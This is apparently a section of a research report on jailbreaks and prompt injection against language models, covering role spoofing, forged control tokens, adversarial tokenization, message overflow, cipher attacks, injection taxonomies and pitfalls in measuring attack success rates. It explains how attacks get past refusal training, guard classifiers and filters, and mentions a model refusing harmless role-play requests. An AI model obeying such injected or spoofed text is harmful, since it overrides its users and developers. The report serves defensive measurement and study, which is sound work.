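When few attacks succeed, protections outside the model can be much of the reason. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that browser attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without Anthropic's safeguards and 0.5% with them.

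Newer models show a similar range. Gray Swan, an AI security company, keeps a public record of safety tests. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

These results are compatible with the ratio of about 100% for Opus 5 because they measure different things. Edelman and colleagues gave the attacker unusual freedom, focused on one kind of attack, and compared the result with what the model would do for its user. The benchmarks combine many attacks into one total, so a low figure doesn't show how a model handles role spoofing.

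Memorisation could also explain part of the gap, because a model can learn to recognise common attacks without learning to use its control tokens. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. This makes a model less likely to memorise exact items, but it can still learn the general type. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and that it trained another model to find new attacks. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter has warned of long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. His description suggests that attackers are exploiting structural cues as well as style.

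### Whether a misreading by the model counts as parsing

Researchers can describe role confusion as a parsing failure or a training failure. The case for calling it a parsing failure is that the model follows its rules correctly but applies them to the wrong person. If a model obeys its user and mistakes someone else for the user, it will obey that person. Edelman and colleagues draw a similar distinction between role spoofing, which relies on the model respecting the ranking of roles, and the many jailbreaks that persuade a model to ignore it.

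Their evidence fits this account. Most of the models treated an impostor's requests much like the user's, and the models they questioned misattributed exactly the passages that had fooled them. Agent data injection also supports it, since a model that reports the wrong delivery time isn't disobeying anyone.

The distinction also affects what developers should train models to do. Ye and colleagues argue that teaching a model to distrust certain requests, such as requests to upload files, makes it distrust them even when they come from its user. If the model identified the source correctly, it could refuse an upload instruction in a web page and still upload the file when the user asks.

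The objection is that a language model has no separate parser. Training on examples adjusts the same weights to teach it both to recognise sources and to refuse harmful requests. The control tokens are in its input, and Edelman and colleagues prove that even a two-layer model could use them correctly. A model that doesn't use them has learned the wrong rule from its training data. Edelman and colleagues call role spoofing a failure to generalise beyond that data, and accept that training future models on such attacks may solve it. Nobody calls it a parsing error when a model reveals a discount code to someone posing as the owner's grandmother, though that is also a failure to generalise.

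This objection explains how the fault arose, but it doesn't show that the readings agree. Android's two programs produced different readings because a programmer mishandled signed numbers, and the result was still a parser differential. Similarly, the application attributes the caterer's sentence to a tool while the model attributes it to the user, however the model acquired that habit. The grandmother case is different because the application and the model both attribute the message to the customer. Role spoofing and agent data injection therefore count as parsing-ambiguity attacks, under the definition used here, when the model has actually misidentified the source.

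The objection is stronger for repairs. Nobody can correct nine lines of code in a language model, and retraining it breaks the repair test's condition that the model stay the same. The probe avoids this problem because it leaves the model unchanged and rejects a tool result only when the model's reading differs from the application's, much as the office could reject any order with two guest lines. If the probe stops an attack, that is fairly good evidence that the attack required a misreading, provided the probe measures what its designers think it does.

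Some injections probably work without any misreading. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, the agent still uploaded the file in 2% of the cases with the lowest Userness. It may have correctly identified the command as coming from the web page and followed it anyway. About 30% of the attempts with the highest Userness failed, perhaps because the agent attributed the command to the user but refused it as unsafe.

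## How these attacks differ from other jailbreaks

Better parsing won't fix an agent that correctly attributes a command to a web page and obeys it anyway. Most jailbreak research concerns failures of this sort, in which the model reads a request correctly but answers it when it should refuse.

### Two ways that refusal training fails

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave an early and still influential explanation of why jailbreaks work in *Jailbroken*. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all long since replaced, and proposed that refusal training fails in two ways.

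One kind of jailbreak exploits what researchers call "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant to open its reply with a cheerful agreement and then give a discount code it is supposed to withhold. The cheerful opening is harmless, so the assistant's training to follow instructions makes it likely to comply. Text that opens this way rarely continues with a refusal, so its training on ordinary text then makes it likely to give the code.

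Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 32 harmful requests. It answered 22% of them when told to start with an agreeable phrase, but only 6% when told to start with "Hello!". Instructions that ruled out the usual wording of a refusal succeeded 25% of the time, and the reverse instructions never did. The attacks therefore depended on the conflict between aims, not merely on extra text in the prompt.

The second way is "mismatched generalization". A model learns from a much wider range of text in its initial training than in its safety training, so it can have abilities that the safety training never covered. For example, it may have learned to read encoded text from the web but seen refusals only in ordinary language. GPT-4 answered 34% of requests written in one common encoding, and Claude v1.3 answered 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding. Wei and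 colleagues conclude that a safety mechanism has to be as sophisticated as the model it protects.

Their evidence is indirect, since they couldn't inspect how the companies had trained these models. Their attacker could only type into a chat, without changing the system prompt or the message history. This excludes attacks through address bars, tool results and other people's emails, so the two explanations concern what happens inside one model. They come close to describing parser differentials once, when they note that a filter can't flag a message it can't decode.

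### What later taxonomies changed

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) keeps these two categories and adds two more. One is a lack of robustness, where a small change that wouldn't affect a person's answer changes the model's. The other covers mixed attacks.

They also divided mismatched generalization by whether the attacker interferes with the model's input or its output. An attacker can interfere with the output by, for instance, writing the first words of the model's reply or changing how the software picks each token. A company can prevent this by not offering such controls, unless people can download the model and run it themselves. Software changes can therefore fix some failures of refusal training, even though no two components parsed the same input differently.

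Other schemes classify attacks by technique. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) defined seven families, including impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation. They had 48 students attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model, and labelled the 1,364 conversations, 185 of which were successful attacks. Obfuscation had the lowest success rate, at 9.4%, and a family that includes gradual escalation had the highest, at 17.2%. Most conversations received several labels, so these rates don't isolate the effect of any one family.

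Researchers disagree about how to treat such combinations. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) assigns each attack to its dominant mechanism, chosen from a list of 17. *JailBound* (2026) has a separate category for hybrids. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) keeps the two original failure modes but uses them to explain why techniques that a model resists one at a time might succeed together.

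Grouping attacks by how their text looks can put attacks that work for different reasons in the same category. *BELLS-O* (2026), which tests guards, lists TokenBreak with encodings, rare languages and optimised suffixes as forms of obfuscation. This suits its purpose, since a guard should catch all of them. But TokenBreak exploits the way a guard splits words, while a suffix can work on a model with no guard. Similarly, *JailBound* has one category for requests split across messages, encodings or tokens. A request spread over three messages might get past the model itself, whereas a word split into three tokens might get past only a guard.

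### Role-play, pressure, suffixes and ciphers

In role-play and persuasion attacks, such as the customer posing as the owner's grandmother, every component interprets the message the same way. Whether the attack works depends largely on the model's refusal training. In tests by Wei and colleagues, one popular role-play prompt succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4 and 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on none to Claude v1.3. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude against harmful role-play so thoroughly that it also refused a harmless request in that form. Still, for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks they tried on Claude got an answer.

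Gradual pressure spreads the request over a conversation. The customer might ask how the shop's sales work, then what its codes usually look like, and finally what today's code is. When Giarrusso and colleagues' students used this technique alone, it succeeded in 12 of 36 conversations. The model usually has the whole conversation and misjudges it. But a guard that checks one message at a time receives less text than the model does. Giving that guard the whole conversation might stop the attack.

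An optimised suffix is a string, found by a computer search, that makes a refusal less likely when it follows a request. The request stays in plain words, so the attack doesn't depend on the system misreading it. Peláez-González and colleagues note that many suffixes are gibberish, which a filter can detect by measuring how improbable the text is, but that others are readable and would pass. A string fitted to one model can also work on another. Giarrusso and colleagues let their students try ready-made strings from earlier research, and these succeeded in 12 of 51 conversations, a higher rate than any of the seven families achieved.

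Jailbreaks that use ciphers or rare languages work only on models that can read the cipher or language, so they can work on more models as models improve. An attack that exploits parsing ambiguity in conventional software depends much less on the model. For example, the office that received the repeated guest number would order 120 lunches whichever model it used.

The table compares these families with four kinds of parsing-ambiguity attack. The third column is a matter of inference throughout.

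| Attack | What fails | Does the model recognise the request as harmful? | Would a software repair stop it? | Is it likely to carry over to other systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play and persuasion | Refusal training | Often, but other aims outweigh the harm | No | Depends on each model's refusal training |
| Gradual pressure | Refusal training, sometimes also a guard | Perhaps only late in the conversation | Only if a guard was reading less than the model | Probably, since it needs no knowledge of the software |
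| Optimised suffix | Refusal training | Normally yes, but less reliably with the suffix | No, though a filter can catch gibberish | Often |
| Cipher or rare language | Refusal training, a filter, or both | Often not | Only if the filter's reading was at fault | To models that can read it |
| Broken link or repeated field | Conventional software | There may be no harmful request to recognise | Yes | To systems with the same parsers |
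| Text that a guard splits badly | Guard classifier | Possibly, and it may still refuse | Often | To systems with similar guards |
| Forged control token | Tokenizer | Often not, since the user could properly ask for the same thing | Partly, because imitation markers can still work | To models with the same markers |
| Role spoofing with ordinary text | The model's identification of the source | Often not, for the same reason | Not by changing the tokenizer | To models from several companies |

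"Software repair" here means making two readings agree, as in the repair test. A company could also block a popular role-play prompt with a rule that matches its wording, but that would add a filter rather than correct a misreading.

### A cipher with two possible victims

Suppose a customer uses a simple cipher to ask the shop's assistant for the discount code. The shop has a filter that blocks requests for codes, and the model can read the cipher.

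If the filter lets the message through and the model refuses, the filter has failed but there is no jailbreak. If the model answers, the cause depends on whether it would have refused the same request in plain English. If it would have, its refusal training has a gap, which is mismatched generalization. But the shop may have relied on the filter alone and never told the model to keep codes secret. In that case, the model did nothing it had learned to avoid, and the only failure was that the filter read the request as a string of meaningless letters. This is a parsing-ambiguity attack, because the rules permit meaningless letters but forbid the request.

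A tester can tell these cases apart by decoding the message for the filter alone, then for the model alone. If the filter blocks the decoded version, the attack depended on the filter being unable to read the cipher. If the model refuses the decoded version but answers the original, its refusal training doesn't extend to the cipher. Both can be true of the same message, in which case fixing either the filter or the model would stop the attack.

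The same reasoning applies to a rare language that the model processes better than the filter does. Peláez-González and colleagues point out that an unsafe request can be caught either before or after the model answers. A shop could therefore also check the reply, where a code would still be easy to find if the reply was in plain English.

### Adversarial tokenization

*Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) describes an attack that changes how a text is split into tokens but leaves its characters the same, whereas TokenBreak changes the text itself. Llama 3's tokenizer normally splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but its vocabulary also allows "peng" and "uin". Someone who can send token numbers directly to the model can choose the second split.

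Splitting text into unusual tokens helps an attacker only if the model can still understand the text. Geh and colleagues tested this by asking three small models 15 multiple-choice questions. They split each question in 128 random ways at each degree of difference from the standard split. Accuracy fell gradually as the difference grew, so a moderately unusual split kept most of the meaning.

The attack was tested in three settings, including an ordinary jailbreak and an attack on a guard classifier. The jailbreak was scored from 0 for a refusal or useless answer to 1 for a full answer to the harmful request. The attack on the classifier was scored by the share of harmful requests the classifier labelled safe. The table shows the results for AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions.

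| System | Measure | Standard tokens | Adversarial tokens |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 | Average score | 0.023 | 0.275 |
| Gemma 2 | Average score | 0.020 | 0.150 |
| OLMo 2 | Average score | 0.015 | 0.214 |
| Llama Guard | Requests missed | 3.27% | 16.15% |
| ShieldGemma | Requests missed | 53.27% | 63.27% |

On Llama 3, this attack did better than any of the three established jailbreaks tested alongside it. On Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, at least one of the others did considerably better, although combining methods sometimes raised the score further. ShieldGemma missed more than half of the requests anyway, so its result is little evidence about tokens.

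In the third setting, prompt injection, an honest user asked a harmless question and an attacker added an instruction to reply with something offensive. Across 440 combinations of question, instruction and target phrase, the unusual tokens consistently made the models more likely to follow the attacker's instruction.

Geh and colleagues offer an explanation close to mismatched generalization. Initial training is so extensive that a model learns to understand words split in many different ways. Safety training uses far less data, all of it split in the standard way, so the model can understand unusually split requests that it fails to refuse.

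Splitting a harmful request into unusual tokens does not meet the full definition of a parsing-ambiguity attack, because no checking component mistook the input for something permitted by reading it differently from the model. The harmful request was in plain words. In the guard tests, Llama Guard and Llama 3 shared a tokenizer and received the same unusual tokens, and both performed worse. The attack does pass the repair test, at least in principle, because a service can turn the tokens back into text and split it again in the standard way, which removes the attack without changing the model.

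Adversarial tokenization is therefore better classed as a failure of refusal training, even though the remedy is in software. Splitting the text into tokens again works because it returns the input to a form that the safety training covered, not because it reconciles two readings.

The remedy of converting tokens to text and back can lose information, because several token numbers can stand for the same text (Llama 3 has 309,862 such pairs). A service could instead accept only text, but some developers need to send tokens for their own work, and attackers could still break up words by misspelling them. Neither measure stops somebody who runs an open model on their own computer.

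### ChatBug and the missing template

Developers do most safety training on conversations that follow the chat template. In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested how eight models respond when a user departs from that template, and used another model, Llama Guard 2, to judge the answers.

In a format mismatch, the user leaves out or replaces the chat template markers that the model expects. Without any markers, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 50.0% of requests, compared with none when the template was correct. GPT-3.5's rate rose from 6.3% to 76.9%. With another model's template, however, Llama 3's rate was at most 1.5%, so its refusals apparently depended more on the text looking like a conversation than on its own markers. Vicuna, an older open model, gave harmful answers to 37.9% of requests under another model's template.

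In the other attack, a message overflow, the user's text runs past the point where the model's reply should begin and supplies the reply's first words. The model then tends to continue what seems to be its own answer. Compared with plain requests, this raised the rate of harmful answers on all eight models. The most effective version raised it from 0% to 94.1% on Llama 3 and from 0% to 48.1% on Claude 3.

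Of the two attacks, only message overflow can exploit parsing ambiguity. If somebody runs an open model on their own computer and leaves out the chat template, no second component interprets the input, so there is no other interpretation to conflict with the model's. The refusal training didn't cover that format. Message overflow can be a parsing-ambiguity attack if the application records the whole text as the user's while the model treats the end of it as its own words. Like role confusion, this is a mistake about who wrote the text. Some services, however, deliberately let developers write the start of a reply. The application then knows who wrote those words, and the weakness comes from offering the feature, as it did with Copilot links, which were designed to carry prompts.

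A hosted service can prevent a format mismatch by applying the template itself. Jiang and colleagues had no way to attempt one on the Gemini and Claude services they tested. They also tried to repair Vicuna by training it on both attacks. After 20 passes through the data, format mismatches no longer worked and message overflows succeeded in at most 6.4% of cases, but Vicuna's score on a test of general conversation fell from 6.28 to 6.02. Applying the template in software avoids this decline, but it can't protect a model that the attacker controls.

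### Jailbreaks, injections and attacks that are both

An overflow that makes a model answer a harmful request is a jailbreak. An overflow that overrides a developer's instructions is also a prompt injection under some definitions. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) defines a jailbreak as an attack on the refusals that developers trained into a model, and a prompt injection as any attack in which the attacker's text overrides instructions from an application or its user.

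Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap, but neither category contains the other. Posing as a grandmother to get a harmful answer from a model with no other instructions is only a jailbreak. Making a shop's AI assistant recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it doesn't bypass the model's safety training. An email that makes an office AI assistant write a threatening letter to a caterer would be both.

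This report uses a wider definition of a jailbreak, so persuading the shop's assistant to give out a discount code counts as one. Damianakis and Psounis would call it an injection if the assistant's instructions included the rule against giving out codes. Because of such differences, one survey can count a whole group of attacks as jailbreaks while another counts them as injections.

Parsing-ambiguity attacks include both injections and jailbreaks. A forged message from the manager is an injection. The order for 12 and 120 lunches is a jailbreak under the wider definition but not an injection, because it contains no text that a model wrongly parses as an instruction.

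### How PIAtlas divides the cases

Damianakis and Psounis present a taxonomy called PIAtlas, which classifies injections only by how the attacker constructs the text. They set aside how the text arrives, what the attacker wants and how the attacker found the wording. This leaves six classes, each defined by the part of the text that the attacker changes:

- **Instruction manipulation** changes the command itself, for example by cancelling earlier instructions.
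- **Structural spoofing** changes the apparent source through markers, fake messages or fake tool results.
- **Obfuscation** changes how legible the text is.
- **Social engineering** gives a reason to comply.
- **Scenario framing** changes the role or world in which the model acts.
- **Output coercion** constrains the form of the reply.

The next table places some of the attacks discussed so far in PIAtlas and compares the result with the definition of a parsing-ambiguity attack.

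| Case | Place in PIAtlas | Parsing-ambiguity attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Forged control token in an email | Structural spoofing | Yes |
| An outsider claims in ordinary prose to be the manager | Social engineering | Only if the model mistakes the source |
| Cipher | Obfuscation | Only if a filter failed to read it |
| Optimised suffix | Usually obfuscation | No |
| Invisible characters | Obfuscation | Yes, if a person approved the visible text |
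| White text on a white page | Outside the taxonomy, as a matter of delivery | Yes, if a person approved the visible page |
| Gradual pressure | Social engineering, with the sequence of turns as delivery | Not usually |
| Fake record of what the assistant has already said | Structural spoofing | Yes, if the model accepts it as its own |
| Demand that the reply start in a certain way | Output coercion | No |

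PIAtlas spreads parsing-ambiguity attacks over several classes and leaves some out. The attack on the Atlas address bar would probably count as a plain command, because the malformed link that made it work was only the means of delivery. That is reasonable for a taxonomy of text, but someone choosing a fix needs to know which components parsed the input differently, and this often can't be determined from the text alone.

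Damianakis and Psounis also compared PIAtlas with 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and sets of labels. Of the 1,488 categories in these, 779 matched at least one of the six classes, and the other 709 covered something else, such as the attacker's goal. Structural spoofing was the class that appeared least often in the earlier schemes. Only 8 of the 29 schemes they show in detail have a category for it, and Wei and colleagues' isn't one of them.

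Attackers use structural spoofing more than its neglect would suggest. It appeared in 35% of 4,663 attack templates drawn mostly from published benchmarks, and in 76% of 4,000 from a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant. A language model assigned the labels, which closely matched one researcher's labels on a sample of 300. But the 76% figure comes from a single competition, and only about 2% of the distinct entries in that competition and one other achieved their goal, so it shows what people try against a defended assistant, not necessarily what works.

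Only 38.3% of the templates in the benchmark group belonged to a single class, and the median template combined two classes and three techniques. For example, an email to the office assistant might contain a forged marker, a claim that the sender is the manager's boss, and a command to cancel Thursday's lunch. PIAtlas would give this email three labels, the MLCommons benchmark would require a single label, and *JailBound* might classify it as a hybrid.

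If a study reported only the forged marker, a developer might fix the tokenizer and expect the attack to stop. But the email would still contain the claim about the boss, which might work by itself. To find out which part mattered, a tester has to remove each part in turn and test the rest together.

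## Why success rates are hard to interpret

An overall success rate combines the results of every part of the system under attack. Suppose a tester sends a shop's AI assistant 1,000 requests for today's discount code, each with some of its words broken up. The guard classifier lets 40% through, and the model correctly interprets half of those. It complies with 30% of these, so 60 attempts succeed, or 6%.

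The table shows three changes that would each cut the number of successes to 6.

| | Passed the guard | Understood | Got the code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original system | 400 | 200 | 60 |
| Guard passes only 4% | 40 | 20 | 6 |
| Model complies with only 3% of what it understands | 400 | 200 | 6 |
| Model understands only 5% of what it receives | 400 | 20 | 6 |

A better guard and better refusal training give the same overall rate, 0.6%, but leave different weaknesses. If the shop improves only the guard, a customer who finds another way past it reaches a model that still complies 30% of the time. In the last row, the shop has switched to a model that can't read broken-up words. The rate falls just as far, but the attacks could work again after the next upgrade. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* lists failure to interpret the altered prompt, alongside genuine robustness, as one possible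 reason why some jailbreaks in its own results hardly increased unsafe responses or even reduced them.

Three studies of the original system could also report three different rates: 40% for the guard, 30% for how often the model complies with requests it understands, and 6% for the whole assistant. All three would be correct, because they count different outcomes or divide by different numbers of attempts. Most of the TokenBreak results, for example, are rates for the guard alone.

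### Layers tested one at a time

Multiplying the three percentages gives the right answer here only because each one applies to the attempts that survived the previous step. Testers often measure each safeguard separately instead, and the results may not combine so neatly. Suppose two filters miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same attacks. The share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

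where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each filter misses half of the attacks and their misses are unrelated, ρ is 0 and both miss 25%. If ρ is 0.6, both miss 40%.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out that even this formula assumes both filters receive the same input. In a deployed system, one layer may change the text before it reaches the next, and an attacker can adjust to the whole system. They tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak refusal training, using 100 harmful requests and an attacker who knew each defence. The attack success rate was 74% without safeguards and 3% with only the guard classifier.

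Because the guard accounted for nearly all of the protection, Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the other six safeguards without it. They predicted that 47% of requests would get past the six combined, because that share had got past every one of them in separate tests. The actual figure was 57%. The best single safeguard let through 65%, so combining the six lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points instead of the predicted 18.

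A safeguard's block rate can also be a poor guide to how much protection it adds. One safeguard blocked 98% of the harmful requests when they came in plain words. But without it, the model answered only 7% of those requests, so the safeguard could prevent at most seven successes per hundred requests. The rate can vary with the attack, too. Another safeguard, which flags improbable text, blocked every prompt that ended in a known gibberish suffix but none of the prompts that the attacker had written in fluent sentences.

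Success rates may overstate the practical risk of jailbreaks when a study tests a model without the filters that usually surround it. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, argue that earlier studies did this. Nearly every jailbreak technique the team tried could be detected by at least one filter. A product benefits only if its filter detects the attack in question, and Xin and colleagues also found that filters could better balance catching attacks with not flagging harmless text.

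### What the evaluator counts

A person or, more often, a program decides whether each response counts as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of judging success, using eight attacks on three open models. One attack, which translated harmful requests into languages such as Scots Gaelic and Zulu, succeeded in 96.0% of cases when judged by a program that looked for the usual refusal phrases, and in 2.7% when judged by a language model that assessed whether the response was specific and convincing.

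Much of the difference came from responses that neither refused nor helped. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The model had apparently treated translation as the task. In the shop example, these attempts would have passed the guard and failed at the next step, but a search for refusal phrases counts them as successes because it doesn't check whether the model interpreted the request correctly.

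No evaluator was always the strictest. An attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story had a success rate of 0% under a third evaluator, a trained classifier, but 37.3% under the language model. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels to show which evaluator was right. With only 50 requests per model, they don't claim the differences are statistically significant, though a gap of 93 points is hard to attribute to chance.

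An evaluator with the same overall accuracy on two systems can still make one look safer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express the expected result as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the evaluator recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the evaluator is right about 80% of responses from each. If TPR is 0.90 and FPR is 0.30 for one system, the measured rate is 60%. If they are 0.76 and 0.16 for the other, it is 46%.

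Evaluator errors also affect comparisons between attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that prompts with strange strings of characters may cause a model to produce nonsense, which some evaluators mistake for a successful jailbreak. Attacks on tokenizers and guards often use unusual text, so an evaluator that is accurate on ordinary jailbreaks may be less accurate on these attacks.

Tests of AI agents can avoid some of these problems by checking what the agent did, such as whether it called the attacker's tool, but the result can still depend on the test's settings. Zhan and colleagues counted an attack as failed if the model reached its length limit before writing a tool call. With a limit of 1,536 tokens, this happened in 11.8% of the attacks with reserved tokens on Seed-OSS-36B. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens increased the measured success rate from 78.8% to 85.0%.

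### How many tries each request gets

The name "attack success rate" suggests a share of attempts, but many studies count requests instead. They try each request several times and record a success if any response passes. If every try has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

More tries make an attack more likely to succeed at least once, even though the attack itself is no better. If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 60% in 90 tries and about 98% in 392.

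Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from a published comparison in which one jailbreak scored 89% and another 31%. The first could draw on 392 responses to each request, while the second had only one. The gap may still reflect a real difference between the methods, but the comparison can't establish that.

Researchers repeated plain requests to Llama 2, an older model from Meta, 50 times each with a setting that made its answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study with the same requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88%, though with a different evaluator. Neither figure is a good measure of danger, because some of the requests were hardly harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. But the results suggest that repeating a plain request can work about as well as a sophisticated attack.

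Nguyen and colleagues found something similar without raising the randomness. None of 50 harmful requests succeeded when Llama 2 answered each one once, but when it answered each one 100 times, half succeeded at least once according to the language-model evaluator. A rise from 0% to 50% can therefore be attributed to a forged marker only if the tester allowed the same number of tries with and without it.

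### Tokens that no text could produce

Researchers who test open models often send them token IDs directly, but a real attacker usually has to send text, which the deployed system may tokenize differently. For example, a tester might tokenize "bar" and "stool" separately and join the results, while the deployed system receives "barstool" and may split it into "bars" and "tool". If it does, there is a parser differential between the test software and the deployed system, and the measured success rate applies to a token sequence that nobody could produce by typing text.

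*AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents tools for testing jailbreaks, found that tests commonly include token sequences that no text could produce. Existing software usually checked the attacker's text by itself and so missed tokens that merged with the neighboring text. In 3,000 runs of one attack, checking the whole conversation rejected about 2% more of the candidate prompts, and 94% of the runs contained at least some of these. In a few cases, up to 15% of the prompts that had passed the older checks were impossible to produce from text.

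Correcting this and other tokenization errors, such as misplaced spaces and wrong end-of-message tokens, gave success rates "up to 28% higher" on some models, with the same model weights, requests and attack algorithm. *AdversariaLLM* doesn't specify whether this figure is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. If the original rate were 40%, a relative increase of 28% would bring it to about 51%, while an increase of 28 points would bring it to 68%.

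The 28% figure is a maximum, so it can't be used to correct the results of other studies. Errors can also go in either direction. Counting an impossible prompt as a success makes an attack look stronger than it is, while a misplaced space in the chat template can make it look weaker. When two papers report different rates for the same attack on the same model, part of the difference may come from code that neither paper describes.

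### A measure with no room to fall

Tokenization also underlies a disagreement over forged message markers. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) split the markers in an attack on Qwen3-8B into single characters, so the model no longer received them as reserved control tokens. The probability that the model would call the attacker's tool fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. They concluded that the attack depended on the markers' tag-like appearance rather than on the control tokens.

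Zhan and colleagues kept the characters of an attack the same, changed only the tokens, and reached a different conclusion. On their cases, splitting the markers into single characters lowered the attack success rate on the same model by 54 percentage points. To find out why, they applied the measure Deng and colleagues used to their own data. The last row of the table uses a control with the same number of extra tokens.

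| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability of the attacker's tool, reserved tokens | 99.998% | 95.52% |
| Probability of the attacker's tool, single characters | 99.860% | 55.72% |
| Fall in probability | 0.14 points | 39.80 points |
| Fall in successful attacks | 54.2 points | 37.3 points |

On Qwen3-8B, the probability measure reproduced the earlier null result almost exactly. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probability fell by about 40 points. Zhan and colleagues attribute the difference to how close each model's probability started to the maximum. Qwen3-8B gave the attacker's tool a probability above 99% in all 209 cases in this comparison, so a weaker attack could still leave it near 100%. On Llama-3.1-8B, only about half of the 184 cases started that high.

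The probability moved so little because it was already near its ceiling. The way Zhan and colleagues measured it probably explains much of why it stayed above 99% while more than half of the attacks stopped working. They gave the model the opening of a tool call and calculated which of the available tools it would name next. This leaves out the earlier decision whether to call a tool at all, and any reasoning Qwen3-8B would have done first. As in the shop example, the probability and the success rate apply to different steps, so an attack that fails because the model calls no tool wouldn't lower the probability.

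Deng and colleagues also restricted their test to cases where the forged template worked and a plain-language injection failed. This restriction doesn't seem to have hidden the effect, because when Zhan and colleagues applied the same restriction to their main experiment, the advantage of reserved tokens on Qwen3-8B rose from 8.1 to 12.8 points.

That main experiment split the markers in the tokenizer's usual way, into a few pieces instead of single characters. The value of reserved tokens on one model with one kind of attack could therefore be about 0.1, 8 or 54 points, depending on the split and the measure. The 8-point figure is the most relevant to a developer who wants to know what the standard tokenizer option would achieve, because that option splits the markers the same way.

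### Layers that outsiders can't inspect

The researchers in that dispute could choose the tokens because they ran the models themselves. Companies that host models normally accept only text, then tokenize it and build the full prompt on their own servers. An outsider who sends a forged marker can't tell whether the service removed it, or whether it reached the model as one reserved token or several ordinary ones.

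Zhan and colleagues had this problem when comparing their results with those of an earlier study, *ChatInject*. On Qwen3-8B, their forged template succeeded in 84.8% of cases, compared with 65.9% in the earlier study, which used a hosted service. The service might have converted fewer of the markers into reserved tokens. But the plain-language attack, which has no markers, also did better in the newer tests (20.4% compared with 10.7%). Something other than the markers must therefore account for part of the difference, but the hosted results aren't enough to identify it.

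Unless a service labels blocked responses, an outside tester can't tell how many failures came from its filters and how many from the model's own refusals. If 60 of 1,000 attempts succeed, a filter might have passed 40% of the attempts, or it might have passed all of them to a model that refused more often.

Companies can find out which layer failed by switching one off, as in the browser tests of Opus 4.8 with and without Anthropic's safeguards. An outsider can only vary the input, for example by sending the same request in plain words, and guess from the pattern of replies which layer failed. Those replies are much weaker evidence than a test with the layer removed.

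### Fixed attacks and attackers who respond

A low success rate may also mean only that the test used old attacks. Many studies run a fixed collection of known prompts against a new defence, and a defence can block those prompts without blocking others. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that a convincing test needs an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and changes the attack in response.

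One study examined 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. The researchers had four kinds of attack and chose the kind most likely to work against each defence. Three kinds used automated searches that used earlier results to improve an attack, and the fourth relied on people, including more than 500 participants in an online competition. The attackers could use a lot of computing power. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't merely fooled the scoring program.

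Most of the 12 defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences try to keep the model focused on the user's task. The AgentDojo benchmark's own fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive attack on the same benchmark succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

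These results show that the original tests overstated how well the defences worked, but the 90% figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary attackers would succeed. Nasr and colleagues deliberately didn't measure how much effort an attacker would need to defeat each defence, and they warn against using their figures to compare defences, because the benchmarks differed. Effort can matter because a defence that takes thousands of attempts to defeat may be good enough for a shop that suspends customers after ten suspicious messages.

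Adaptive attacks also have no single success rate against a given defence. The guard in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study let through 3% of attacks from one adaptive attacker and 19% from another, a language model that rewrote its own prompts and made a thirtieth as many tries. The result depends on which attacker the researchers built, so even a low rate against an adaptive attacker is evidence only about that attacker and perhaps similar ones.

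A fixed test can miss an attacker who switches to a different parsing disagreement. The tokenizer repair that Zhan and colleagues tested looked much stronger against six fixed alternatives than against an attacker who could search for new ones. A fixed test can still confirm that a particular repair closed a particular gap. Android's developers, for instance, needed to know whether the two programs now read the length field the same way, and they could check that with a handful of files.

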